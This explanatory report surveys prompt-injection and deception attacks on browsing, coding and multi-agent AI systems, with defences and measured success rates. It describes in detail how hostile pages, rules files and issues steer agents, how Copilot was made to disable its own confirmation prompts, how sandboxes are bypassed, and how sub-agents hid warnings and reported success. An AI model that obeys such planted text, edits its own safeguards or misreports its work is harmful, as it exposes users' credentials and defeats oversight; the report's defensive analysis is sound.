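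The tests combined five kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or a forged identity, with four harmful results, such as downloading malware or disclosing a card number. They covered five everyday settings, including shopping and job applications. They also varied whether the page contradicted facts the agent already had, and whether the harmful step contradicted the user's goal. They excluded cases with neither contradiction, because an agent that enters personal details to book a flight, for example, is not making a mistake.

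The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average across five open-source agent frameworks, and more than 80% of the time with some strategies, such as forging a trusted identity. All five frameworks ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the rates may be much lower for current products.

A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would not obey the hidden commands used in prompt injection. AgentBait would still deceive it, because the model would treat the page as information and believe it. A filter that looks for text addressed to an AI would also find nothing suspicious. While a fraudster has to persuade people one by one, a page that deceives one agent may deceive thousands of others running the same software.

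A malicious browser extension puts the attacker's code in the browser itself, with permissions the user granted when installing it. An extension that can change every page can insert text into a site the user trusts, or read what the agent types there. Avoiding suspicious websites doesn't prevent this, so users and administrators have to control which extensions they install alongside an agent.

Legitimate extensions can have the same powers. Claude for Chrome is an extension with access to all sites, and it ran JavaScript in test pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it to. For this reason, they advise users to be particularly cautious with it.

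### Controls inside the browser

Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that OpenAI has acknowledged that no model will resist every injection. Developers therefore also restrict what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

**Logged-out browsing** stops an agent from acting with the user's authority, such as by reading their mail or posting under their name. In the Washington tests, Atlas in agent mode saw personalised pages only after the researchers switched it to a logged-in state, but the setting then stayed on. Logged-out browsing suits research on public pages, but rules out most errands that involve an account. It also doesn't protect information that the user includes in the request, such as a card number for a purchase.

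**Limits on sites** restrict where an agent can go during a task. Google's design for Chrome uses "Agent Origin Sets", which are meant to give the agent access only to origins related to the task. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Either limit could stop instructions injected into a product review from sending a shopping agent to the user's bank.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Google decides which sites are related to a task, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. Site limits also offer little protection when the attack stays within an allowed site. An agent that has to answer a forum post needs access to the forum, which is where WASP's attackers put their instructions.

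**Confirmation** requests pause the agent before a sensitive step, such as a payment or a message, until the user approves it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before such steps, while Comet carries on by itself once the user has started it. In the Washington study, confirmation requests blocked many of the simple injections. But the study also cites earlier work showing that people often ignore warnings and that frequent requests make them less careful.

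SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and carries the labels over to any text the model writes from it. If the agent is about to enter labelled data into a different site, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to confirm.

SOPGuard reduced the leak rate on SOPBench to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%. However, the zero leak rate depends on users refusing the harmful transfers. Many useful tasks also move data between sites, such as copying a flight time from an email into a calendar, so a user may see many warnings about harmless transfers before seeing one about a harmful transfer.

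**A separate checker** can examine each action before the browser performs it. Wu and colleagues' version, SUPERVISOR, checks whether the page fits the information the agent already has and whether the action fits the user's goal. In the survey example, it could flag the request for a bank card number, which a customer survey doesn't need. The researchers report that SUPERVISOR cut attack success by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to running time. If the average success rate of 67.5% fell by that much, about one attack in seven would still work.

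Piet and colleagues doubt that such checks can cover everything, because nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. When no rule applies, the system has to ask a person, which brings back the problem of careless approval.

### Fixing the program before reading any page

Another approach, called plan-then-execute, changes the loop itself. The model writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees any web page. For the headphones, the program would search the shop, discard everything over $200, sort the rest by rating and add the top result to the basket. A separate system then runs the program. A review may contain an instruction to open the user's mailbox, but no model reads the review while choosing actions, and the program has no step for opening a mailbox.

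Some tasks need a model to interpret text, such as summarising the complaints in product reviews. The program can pass the reviews to a second model that has no tools and returns only data, such as a summary or a yes-or-no answer. Text on a page can therefore change values in the program and affect which of the branches written in advance runs, but it can't add a new action.

Earlier designs such as CaMeL applied this idea to agents with a small set of named tools. Applying it to websites is harder because the model can't plan to use buttons it hasn't seen. Chow and colleagues solved this for their agent, Baya, by writing a list of operations for each test site by hand, with each operation's inputs and effects. A coding agent uses the list to write a Python program and tests it on made-up responses, without access to the live site. If the program fails in use, the coding agent can revise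 it up to three times, but it receives only restricted error messages, because a message that quoted a customer review could expose it to an attacker's instructions.

Baya was compared with two ReAct agents on 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites. One ReAct agent used only a browser, while the other could also use the sites' programming interfaces and had the same documentation as Baya. The attack figures below are intermediate rates from WASP, averaged over three models and two sites.

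| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks the agent began to follow | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| ReAct with browser and interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| ReAct with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

Surprisingly, Baya completed more tasks than the less restricted ReAct agents. Access to the programming interfaces can't be the whole explanation, because one of the ReAct agents had it too. Baya used about twice as many tokens as that agent and could revise failed programs, which may account for part of its lead. Its lead over the better ReAct agent was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. When both agents ran on Claude and faced WASP attacks on the forum, Baya completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, while the ReAct agent with interfaces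 completed 91.7% and also resisted every attack.

Piet and colleagues sorted 860 WebArena tasks by hand to see how many the method could cover in principle. They judged that 81% needed only ordinary code, while the other 19% also needed a model without tools to interpret text. None of the tasks required a new plan partway through.

This assumes that every site has a complete and trustworthy list of operations, but most don't have one. The forum's programming interface supports only a third of its tasks. WebArena's tasks are also unusually self-contained. A user might well ask a browsing agent to read the day's email and carry out the instructions in it. No program can specify those actions in advance, because they depend on the contents of the emails.

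Even when the program is fixed, an attacker can still feed it bad data. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to delete negative reviews, and a model without tools decides which reviews are negative. An attacker could word a review so that the model misclassifies it, and the program would then wrongly keep or delete it. The attacker can't make the program do anything else, but deleting reviews is already destructive. Both papers assume that the website's owner is honest, so they don't cover the hostile sites in the Washington study.

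Fixed programs also handle unexpected input badly. If the user misspells "furniture", a ReAct agent will probably notice the empty results and correct the search, while a fixed program may report that the shop has none. Piet and colleagues accept that ReAct is better for open-ended exploration, sites that change often and tasks across many websites. These uses include much of what people want from a browsing agent. They suggest using fixed programs by default and letting the agent switch to ReAct only when the user agrees. In that mode, the agent could read pages freely but either couldn't change anything or would have to ask before each change.

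## What does a coding agent on a developer's machine put at risk?

A local coding agent acts through the developer's own account on the computer, whereas a browsing agent acts through websites. Unless something restricts the coding agent, its commands can do anything the developer's could. Damage can spread well beyond the machine because developers keep keys to other systems on it.

### What the agent inherits from the developer

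The agent can read the source code, which may be a company's main asset and may contain passwords someone left in it. It can usually read the developer's credentials too. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives examples of what to protect: the credentials file for AWS (Amazon's cloud service), the folder of SSH keys, and access tokens for GitHub and npm. Someone who stole an AWS key might copy a customer database or rent servers at the company's expense. SSH keys allow a thief to log in to other machines. npm is the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages, so a thief with a publishing token could send a harmful update to everyone who uses the developer's package.

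Many of these credentials are in the same place on every machine, so an attacker can write one instruction that works against many developers. For example, the prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise included the standard location of the AWS file.

The agent also gets a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands. It needs the shell to install packages and run tests, but it can also use the shell to search for keys and upload them. Blocking particular commands doesn't help much, because many ordinary programs can send a file over the network.

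An agent with these powers can do damage without an attacker. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a complaint on the forum of Cursor, a popular AI code editor, that the editor had tried to wipe a user's computer during normal work.

### How hostile text reaches the agent

Programmers constantly use other people's work, and their agents have to read it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists code comments, README files (which introduce a project), documentation, issues and responses from online services among the places where an attacker can hide instructions.

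Some repositories also contain a rules file with instructions for agents working on the project, such as how to name files. The agent is supposed to follow this file, so an attacker who adds a line to it doesn't have to trick the agent into treating that line as an instruction. Developers often copy rules files from the internet. The collection that Liu and colleagues used in their tests had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like.

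*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attack that uses an issue on a public project, where anyone with an account can usually open one. The attacker writes in the issue that private files are needed to fix the bug. When a developer asks an agent to look at the issue, the agent reads those files with the developer's GitHub token and puts their contents in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The attack works because the token covers every repository the developer has authorised, although the task concerns only one.

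A package that the project depends on creates two risks. Installing it can run its scripts, a danger that long predates agents, and its documentation can steer an agent that reads it. Anthropic notes that pinning the package's version and verifying signatures help against harmful code but not against harmful instructions.

### How a changed file becomes a running program

The most direct attack gets the model to run a harmful command. If the harness asks the developer before running commands, the attacker can instead have the agent edit a file that another program will execute later. Development tools run many files from the project folder automatically. For example, Git, which records versions of the code, can run a script at every commit, and an editor can run a task when someone opens the folder. The edit may look like routine work, and some harnesses let an agent edit files without asking.

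GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-53773. Johann Rehberger, who also found the image leak in ChatGPT, discovered it and described it in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He noticed that Copilot's agent mode could create and change project files without approval, and that it saved the changes immediately. He then looked for a file that would give the agent more power, and found the project's settings file for the editor VS Code. One line in that file could turn off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of the editor included it.

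In his demonstration, a developer asks Copilot about a source file that contains hidden instructions. Copilot follows them and adds the line to the settings. The change takes effect immediately, so Copilot can then run shell commands without asking for approval. Rehberger made it open the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that such an attack works, and later showed it downloading malware and connecting the computer to a server that an attacker could control. He also got the attack to work with instructions written in invisible characters, though less reliably.

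An infected agent could also write the instructions into the developer's other projects and upload those projects. Other developers would then download the infected code, and their agents might spread it in the same way. Rehberger describes this as a virus.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft said it already knew of the problem and fixed it in August. According to Maloyan and Namiot, turning on automatic approval now requires explicit action by the user.

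That fix protects one setting, but Rehberger found other files that could be used the same way, such as the editor's list of tasks. If a developer uses several agents, one agent may also be able to edit another's settings. Rehberger recommends that a person approve every file change before the agent makes it. This would prevent the whole class of attack but interrupt the work that people most want to delegate.

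### Flaws before the trust prompt

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the developer answered.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change. The repository contains a Claude Code settings file in which an attacker has defined a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, so it ran the attacker's hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. In the other two flaws, Claude Code also processed something from the folder too early.

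This attack doesn't need prompt injection because the harness executes the hook itself, so even a model that resisted every hostile instruction wouldn't stop it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the harness wait until the developer accepts the folder before reading or executing the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

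Other companies have made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues cite a Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-62222, that also let commands run before the trust prompt.

The fix ensures that the developer's answer takes effect, but the developer can still answer wrongly. Someone who downloads a stranger's code to review it can't know whether to trust it before reading it. If they accept, the hook runs with their full access. It is safer to open such code on a machine or in a container that holds no credentials.

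### Agents in build pipelines

Coding agents also work without a developer present. Some teams have added them to their build pipelines, which are steps that a server runs automatically, such as compiling and testing the code whenever someone proposes a change. The agents review these changes or sort incoming issues.

A pipeline usually runs on a temporary machine, so the developer's personal files are not at risk. But the pipeline needs secrets, such as the key that model usage is billed to, a token for writing to the repository, and sometimes the credentials for publishing a release. On a public project, a stranger can open an issue that both starts the agent and supplies the text it reads. The agent works with nobody watching, and if it can read the secrets and post a comment, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

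*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in these pipelines, cites an April 2026 disclosure called "Comment and control", which reported credential theft through prompt injection in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. Since the problem affected three companies' agents, it probably has more to do with putting strangers' text and valuable secrets in the same job than with any one model.

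A team can separate reading an issue from acting on it. The agent that reads the issue has read-only access to the repository and gets no secrets beyond what it needs to call the model. Its output goes to a second step, which contains no model and can do only one fixed thing, such as adding a label. The drawback is that the agent can no longer fix a bug and upload the result by itself.

### Do attacks succeed 50 to 80% of the time?

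*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that Maloyan and colleagues found attack success rates of 50–80% against production coding agents, including Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor. The source Chu cites does not support this claim.

Maloyan and Namiot reviewed other people's research and say they did not run independent replication experiments. Their range of 41% to 84% for coding editors comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested Cursor and Copilot but not Claude Code. The range "50%~80%" appears in Liu and colleagues' paper as background, describing an earlier study of language models rather than coding agents. Chu's figure may have come from there.

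In a study from May 2025, Liu and colleagues took five rules files from the popular collection and matched each with a real open-source project. They wrote 314 hostile instructions, based on a public library of commands that companies use to test their security software. They removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions and presented each command as a required first step for debugging. For each test, a script opened a project with one of these instructions in its rules file and asked the editor to reorganise the code according to the rules.

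The results for the TypeScript project show how much the rate depended on the product:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, choosing the model automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. The harness therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model, although the researchers ran each test only once.

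Maloyan and Namiot explain the range incorrectly. They give success rates of 84% for stealing data and 41% for gaining lasting access. In the original study, the rates were 55.6% for stealing data, the lowest of any category, and 62.7% for gaining lasting access.

The most important condition in the study is that both editors ran every command without asking for approval. Liu and colleagues argue that developers commonly work this way, and that some attacks succeed even when they don't. They may be right, but the study can't show how often an attack would get past a developer who had to approve the command.

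The researchers counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the intended command or a recognisable part of it. Their automatic scoring was right for 99.1% of the 339 results they checked by hand. But success by this definition is a loose measure of harm, because an editor that listed the machine's settings counted as compromised even if the list never left the machine. Only nine of the 314 instructions were in the category for sending data out.

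The attacks' success also depended on their wording. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, moving or slightly rephrasing the text around the command left 17 or 19 attacks working, but removing the heading or the justification left only one or none. A filter for that wording would have made the editors look much safer than they were, because attackers could still try something else.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) presents the same framework and editor versions, so its evidence is no newer despite the later date. In the 2025 tests, with no safeguard between the model and the shell, Cursor followed the instructions in a poisoned rules file most of the time, and Copilot did so in about half of the attacks or fewer. The tests don't measure how often such attacks succeed against current products.

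### What an operating-system sandbox allows

A sandbox limits what the model's commands can do when they run. Claude Code's sandbox relies on operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If a developer turns the sandbox on and asks the agent to run the project's tests, the harness starts the test command inside the sandbox, and every program the command starts has the same restrictions. If one of those programs tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the model's output.

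According to Anthropic's documentation, commands run by Claude Code can by default read the entire computer, including credential files, except for certain blocked folders. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name them. The developer can block a credential completely or, on Linux, hide it behind a placeholder. A program outside the sandbox then replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to an approved destination, so the agent can use the key without being able to read it.

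Commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. Even within the project, they can't change Claude Code's own settings, the scripts that Git runs automatically, or VS Code's settings folder. Protecting the VS Code folder would stop a shell command from making the change Rehberger used against Copilot.

Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed destinations. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary mode the developer decides whether to allow each new destination. The proxy also refuses names that lead to certain local addresses, including the one where cloud machines get information about themselves. Programs that can't use a proxy, such as many database tools, don't work in the sandbox.

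Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why the limits on files and on the network depend on each other. If network access is unrestricted, a compromised agent could send out any SSH key it can read. If the agent can write to any file, it could alter a system file so that another program makes the connection for it. Because the agent can read so much by default, protecting credentials depends heavily on the network limit.

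That limit has gaps because the proxy normally checks only the site name a program gives and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. A program may be able to name an approved site but reach another one, which is called domain fronting. Approving a broad site such as GitHub creates a simpler route, since the attacker can have an account there too. Cowork's approved connection to Anthropic's own service had the same weakness.

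The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so if a developer blocks shell commands from reading a key, the file-reading tool can still read it unless a permission rule also blocks it. Hooks and local tool servers run with the developer's full access.

Finally, when a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode, the developer has to approve the retry. But if the developer has already created a rule that allows, say, every use of a download program, that rule also approves the retry without a prompt. A strict setting turns these retries off.

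### What stays exposed inside the project

The agent has to be able to change the project, so the sandbox can't protect most of the code in it. Many projects also contain a file of passwords for test databases or online services, and the agent can read that file.

A compromised agent could add a few malicious lines to a test script. The sandbox would allow this because editing scripts is part of the agent's job. When the developer runs the tests the next day in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox, those lines run with full access to the machine. The main protection is reviewing changes before running them, which becomes harder as agents write more code at once.

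Exceptions to the sandbox can remove even this delay. Docker, a tool for running containers, often can't work inside the sandbox, so a developer may let its commands run outside. Docker takes its instructions from a configuration file in the project, and Anthropic warns that Claude can write such a file and then run it outside the sandbox.

### Which protections are on by default?

These protections apply only if someone turns them on, and Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, and if a missing component stops it from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has changed a setting. A developer who leaves the sandbox off relies mainly on permission requests. Claude Code launched with a simple version of these, in which the agent could read freely but had to ask before writing, running commands or using the network. This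 protection weakens as people tire of approving requests.

Other products are harder to compare. Maloyan and Namiot rate the overall vulnerability of Claude Code as low, Gemini CLI as medium, Copilot and OpenAI's Codex CLI as high, and Cursor as critical. They give no reasons for the Codex rating. For Claude Code, they say that confirmation is mandatory and that tool servers run in a sandbox by default. But Anthropic's current documentation describes an option that skips the confirmation prompts, and says that local tool servers run outside the command sandbox. The ratings therefore don't settle whether Codex has safer defaults than Claude Code. They also don't cover GitHub's cloud coding agent separately.

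A useful comparison of coding agents would look at their default settings, mainly whether commands start in a sandbox, whether they can read credentials, which sites they can contact, and whether the agent can leave the sandbox after a failure. A single rating hides these differences, since a product that blocks the network but allows all reading has different weaknesses from one that allows network access but restricts reading.

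### Moving the work to a cloud machine

A developer can also keep the agent away from the computer altogether. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code compares several ways of doing this, which differ mainly in how much they enclose:

| Where the agent works | What the boundary encloses | What a compromised agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox on the developer's machine | Shell commands and the programs they start | The project, most readable files, approved sites |
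| Container on the developer's machine | The whole agent, including its file tools and tool servers | Any folders and credentials the developer makes available, permitted sites |
| Separate virtual machine | The whole agent, with its own operating-system kernel | The same as in a container |
| Anthropic's cloud session | The whole agent, on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages | The repository, limited credentials for it, permitted sites |

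In a cloud session, the agent receives the repository but not the developer's home folder, so there are no AWS credentials to steal unless someone has supplied them. A separate proxy keeps the developer's main GitHub token outside the machine and gives the agent a limited credential, which is less useful to an attacker. If the provider deletes the machine after the task, that also removes any malware the attacker installed on it.

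The source code remains exposed, because the agent can't work without it. Anthropic warns that any environment with a network connection can leak data the agent can read. The developer may also have to put back some credentials, such as passwords, so that the agent can run the tests. An organisation that runs these sessions on its own servers instead is responsible for isolation, network limits and credentials.

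Code that an agent writes on a cloud machine still comes back to the developer. If the agent has followed a hostile instruction, its proposed change may contain a harmful line, which remains after the cloud machine is deleted. A developer who accepts the change and runs it locally gives that line the access the cloud machine was meant to withhold.

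## What changes when several agents work together?

A developer can inspect a coding agent's changes before running them. In a multi-agent system, one agent's output often goes straight to another agent, which acts on it. A hostile document can therefore affect agents that never read it, including agents with more access than the one that did.

### How agents divide a task

Many companies use a lead agent with sub-agents. The lead, also called an orchestrator, splits a task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the results. For example, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a system for analysing company filings in which a lead coordinates five sub-agents. One retrieves documents, another runs calculations, and the rest analyse the results, check them against regulations and produce the output. Sub-agents often have no information about each other, which limits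 what an attacker can do with one of them. The lead is a more valuable target because it can give tasks to all of them.

In other systems, parallel workers share files. Several coding agents might edit the same repository at once and leave notes for each other in a task list. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's response to NIST, warns that this increases the risk of "implicit delegation", where one agent triggers another's action without clear authorisation. If one worker adds "publish the new version" to the list, another may publish it, although no person asked for that.

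Agents can also belong to different parties. A company's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's sales agent for a quote. Neither company controls the other's model or tools, and the two companies want different prices. The purchasing agent has no more reason to trust the reply than to trust a stranger's web page.

### How a poisoned document becomes a colleague's report

Suppose a user asks a lead agent to compare three office-cleaning firms. The lead agent gives the firms' brochures to a research sub-agent, which can read files but can't send anything. One brochure contains a hidden note to AI readers that its prices apply only after the customer emails a list of building access codes to a certain address.

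Nothing leaks while the sub-agent reads the brochure. The sub-agent writes a report with each firm's prices and adds that the second firm needs the access codes before it can confirm a quote. The lead receives this short, well-written report from its own sub-agent but doesn't see the brochure, so it can't tell that the requirement came from hidden text. It asks an email sub-agent to send the codes, and the request looks ordinary to the email sub-agent because it comes from the lead.

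Anthropic calls this trust escalation. The company says in its letter to NIST that a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results or outside data, so the attacker's text gains authority as it moves through the system. Accurate labels don't prevent this, because the harness can correctly label the report as the sub-agent's work even though the attacker supplied the important sentence. The sub-agent may also remove the odd wording a classifier would have detected when it rewrites that sentence in its own style.

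### A false error message that runs malicious code

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked the messages that agents use to coordinate. A sub-agent returns the content it was asked for and a status, such as "finished" or "access denied". The lead agent uses the status to decide which agent to call next.

In their simplest example, a user asks to see a file. The file contains a fake security error claiming that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the lead agent tries to fix it by asking a code-running agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's code. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Here the file-reading agent passes on the attacker's request as if it were a genuine status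 report.

The researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They ran AutoGen with three methods of coordination. Magentic-One has a lead that keeps a record of the task, Selector has a lead that keeps no such record, and the round-robin method calls the agents in a fixed order. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models.

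In the main experiment, a web page led the agents to try to download and run a script that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers had changed the code-running agent to record the attempt instead of running the script. They tested three versions of the false error with two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. For comparison, they also tested injection templates from earlier research and had the user ask for the malicious action directly.

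| System | False error on a web page | Earlier injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These rates are averages over models, and individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. The published averages for AutoGen and MetaGPT are lower than the plain means of the per-model rates. For instance, Magentic-One's four rates have a mean of about 67%, compared with the published 58%. By either measure, the false error worked far more often than the earlier templates.

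Some attacks succeeded after an agent had recognised the danger, because a refusal or warning protects the system only if it reaches the agent that decides what happens next. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a comment not to execute it. The code-running agent then executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but told the lead only that it had succeeded, and the lead told it to run the code.

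A false error on a web page is still an attacker's instruction in content the agent reads, although Triedman and colleagues present this as a different attack from indirect prompt injection. Their comparison used only three earlier templates, so it mainly shows that a message suited to how the system works can succeed where a generic one fails. The comparisons also didn't include a single agent reading the same false error, so the study doesn't show how much of the risk comes from using several agents.

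### Does a stronger lead protect the system?

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested somewhat newer models and did compare single agents with multi-agent systems. Their main system had a lead agent and two sub-agents, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent email. The database had a public table of employees and a private table, which only privileged users could query, with the employees' social security numbers.

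The attacker could not access the private table but could put text in the department name field of the public one. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department someone worked in, the database agent might read the hostile text, fetch the social security numbers and tell the lead to email them to the attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. They ran 3,000 trials per model, with ten attacks in two versions, one of which assumed the attacker knew how the database was organised.

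With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, attacks succeeded about once in every 4 to 9 trials, depending on the version and the size of the database. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less vulnerable, and o4-mini leaked the data in only one condition, about once in 500 trials. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. Even a low rate can matter, because a business may ask its agents hundreds of questions a week.

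Naik and colleagues then combined the strongest and weakest models. A Claude Sonnet 4 lead with GPT-4.1-mini sub-agents leaked the data about once in every 6 to 16 trials, so the stronger lead gave little protection. The database agent had paraphrased the instruction in a way that hid its purpose. With the roles reversed, the attacks failed in every trial in four of six conditions and succeeded at most once in 84 trials in the other two. At least in this system, the stronger model gave more protection when it read untrusted text than when it coordinated.

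To compare a single agent with a multi-agent system, the researchers changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table. When the attacker didn't know the database's structure, GPT-4.1 copied the data in about one in 167 to 250 trials as a single database agent, but in one in 42 to 63 when it also acted as a lead. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks as a single agent but occasionally failed with a lead. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no more vulnerable with a lead. A developer therefore can't predict from tests of a single agent how well a multi-agent system will resist attacks.

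### Instructions that spread between agents

Hostile text can also include instructions for each agent to copy it into its own output, where the next agent will read it. Triedman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari in which such "prompt infection" got GPT-4o systems to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. They also cite a simulation of a company in which a self-copying email spread through employees' AI assistants. How well it spread depended partly on how the assistants retrieved old messages.

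Shared files make it easier for a malicious instruction to spread because the agents don't have to be running at the same time. A worker that reads a poisoned page on Monday may save the instruction in the project's notes, where another worker finds it on Thursday. As with a chat assistant's poisoned memory, restarting the first agent doesn't help. Someone has to find every file the instruction has reached.

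### Which permissions does a delegated task inherit?

The access codes in the cleaning example leaked because the lead could use an agent with more access than the researcher. Delegation can also pass access from the lead to agents that don't need it.

Suppose a manager asks agent A, her personal assistant, to book a trip to Lisbon. A can read her mail, calendar and payroll records. A delegates the booking to agent B, her company's travel agent. B asks agent C, run by an outside booking firm, to find a hotel. C reads a hotel listing that contains hostile instructions.

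| | Full credentials | Reduced credentials |
|---|---|---|
| A gives B | The manager's own login | A token that can read three days of her calendar and pay approved travel firms up to €900, and expires that evening |
| B gives C | The same login | The city, the dates and a price limit, but no token |
| Hostile text can use C to reach | Her mail, calendar and payroll records | The details of the hotel search |
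| The mail server's log shows | An ordinary login by the manager | Nothing, because C can't contact the mail server |

The outside firm's agent can do anything the manager can if it has full credentials. With reduced credentials, each agent can pass on only part of what it received, and the company's servers enforce the limits regardless of what any model has read. The company can also cancel B's token without locking the manager out of her accounts. But if she extends her stay, B has to get a new token from A.

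Even with reduced credentials, C could recommend a fraudulent hotel, and B has permission to pay. Li and colleagues describe this as privilege escalation through a chain of agents, where an agent with little access gets a more powerful one to act for it. The limits on B's token still help, because B can lose at most €900 and can pay only an approved firm. Without a payment limit or an approved list, the company would depend on B noticing the fraud.

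In Naik and colleagues' experiment, access control worked as designed but didn't prevent the leak. The database agent had the permissions of whoever was using it, so the same hostile text was fairly harmless when an ordinary employee asked a question but dangerous when a privileged user did. A developer could have limited the agent to the public table for questions that didn't need the private one.

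In its letter, Anthropic asks whether agent B should inherit agent A's permissions and whether B should pass A's credentials to agent C, but says only that the right approach will vary with the design. Companies in regulated industries are already asking Anthropic these questions. Two emerging standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to each other. Li and colleagues note that the security features of both mainly cover matters such as authentication. A system can therefore verify which agent sent a request without verifying that the user authorised it.

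### When one error looks like agreement

Developers sometimes ask several agents to check the same answer. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and the lead agent follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only about 2.8% of the time. But if all three rely on the same summary, and that summary is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will also be wrong 10% of the time. An attacker who controls the summary can make all three wrong at any time. The lead gets three matching reports whether the summary is correct, wrong by accident, or altered by an attacker.

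Conventional distributed programs exchange messages in fixed formats that software can check, but agents write to each other in ordinary language. A compromised agent can therefore give the others plausible reasons for a false claim, and they may repeat it in their own words, a risk Anthropic calls false consensus.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) presents TrustFork, a benchmark of how newer models handle disagreement between agents. The researchers gave a lead agent four sub-agents and secretly gave one of them a risky goal, such as ignoring a danger or carrying out an attack. The other three worked for the user. The lead couldn't change files itself, so it had to choose a sub-agent for every change. The researchers tested eight models as leads, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in three harnesses and collected 27,826 valid runs.

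When one sub-agent gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the lead agent still acted on the advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and harness. In the OpenCode harness, the figure was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3. Yet Kimi-K3 had the lowest score for actual harm in that harness, so following the risky advice did not always lead to harm. The 72.0% also covers only a small part of the experiment, with just 760 reported runs in which the lead acted on the risky advice after a contradiction.

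Consulting more sub-agents made the lead agent less likely to adopt unsafe advice but did less to stop the risk from spreading. When the lead agent had to hear from all four, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks where at least one gave such advice, compared with 63.8% when it could choose how many to ask. The share of tasks in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points. The additional answers often supported the risky advice. The share of tasks with supporting evidence rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, while the share with contradicting evidence rose from 16.2% to 35.2%.

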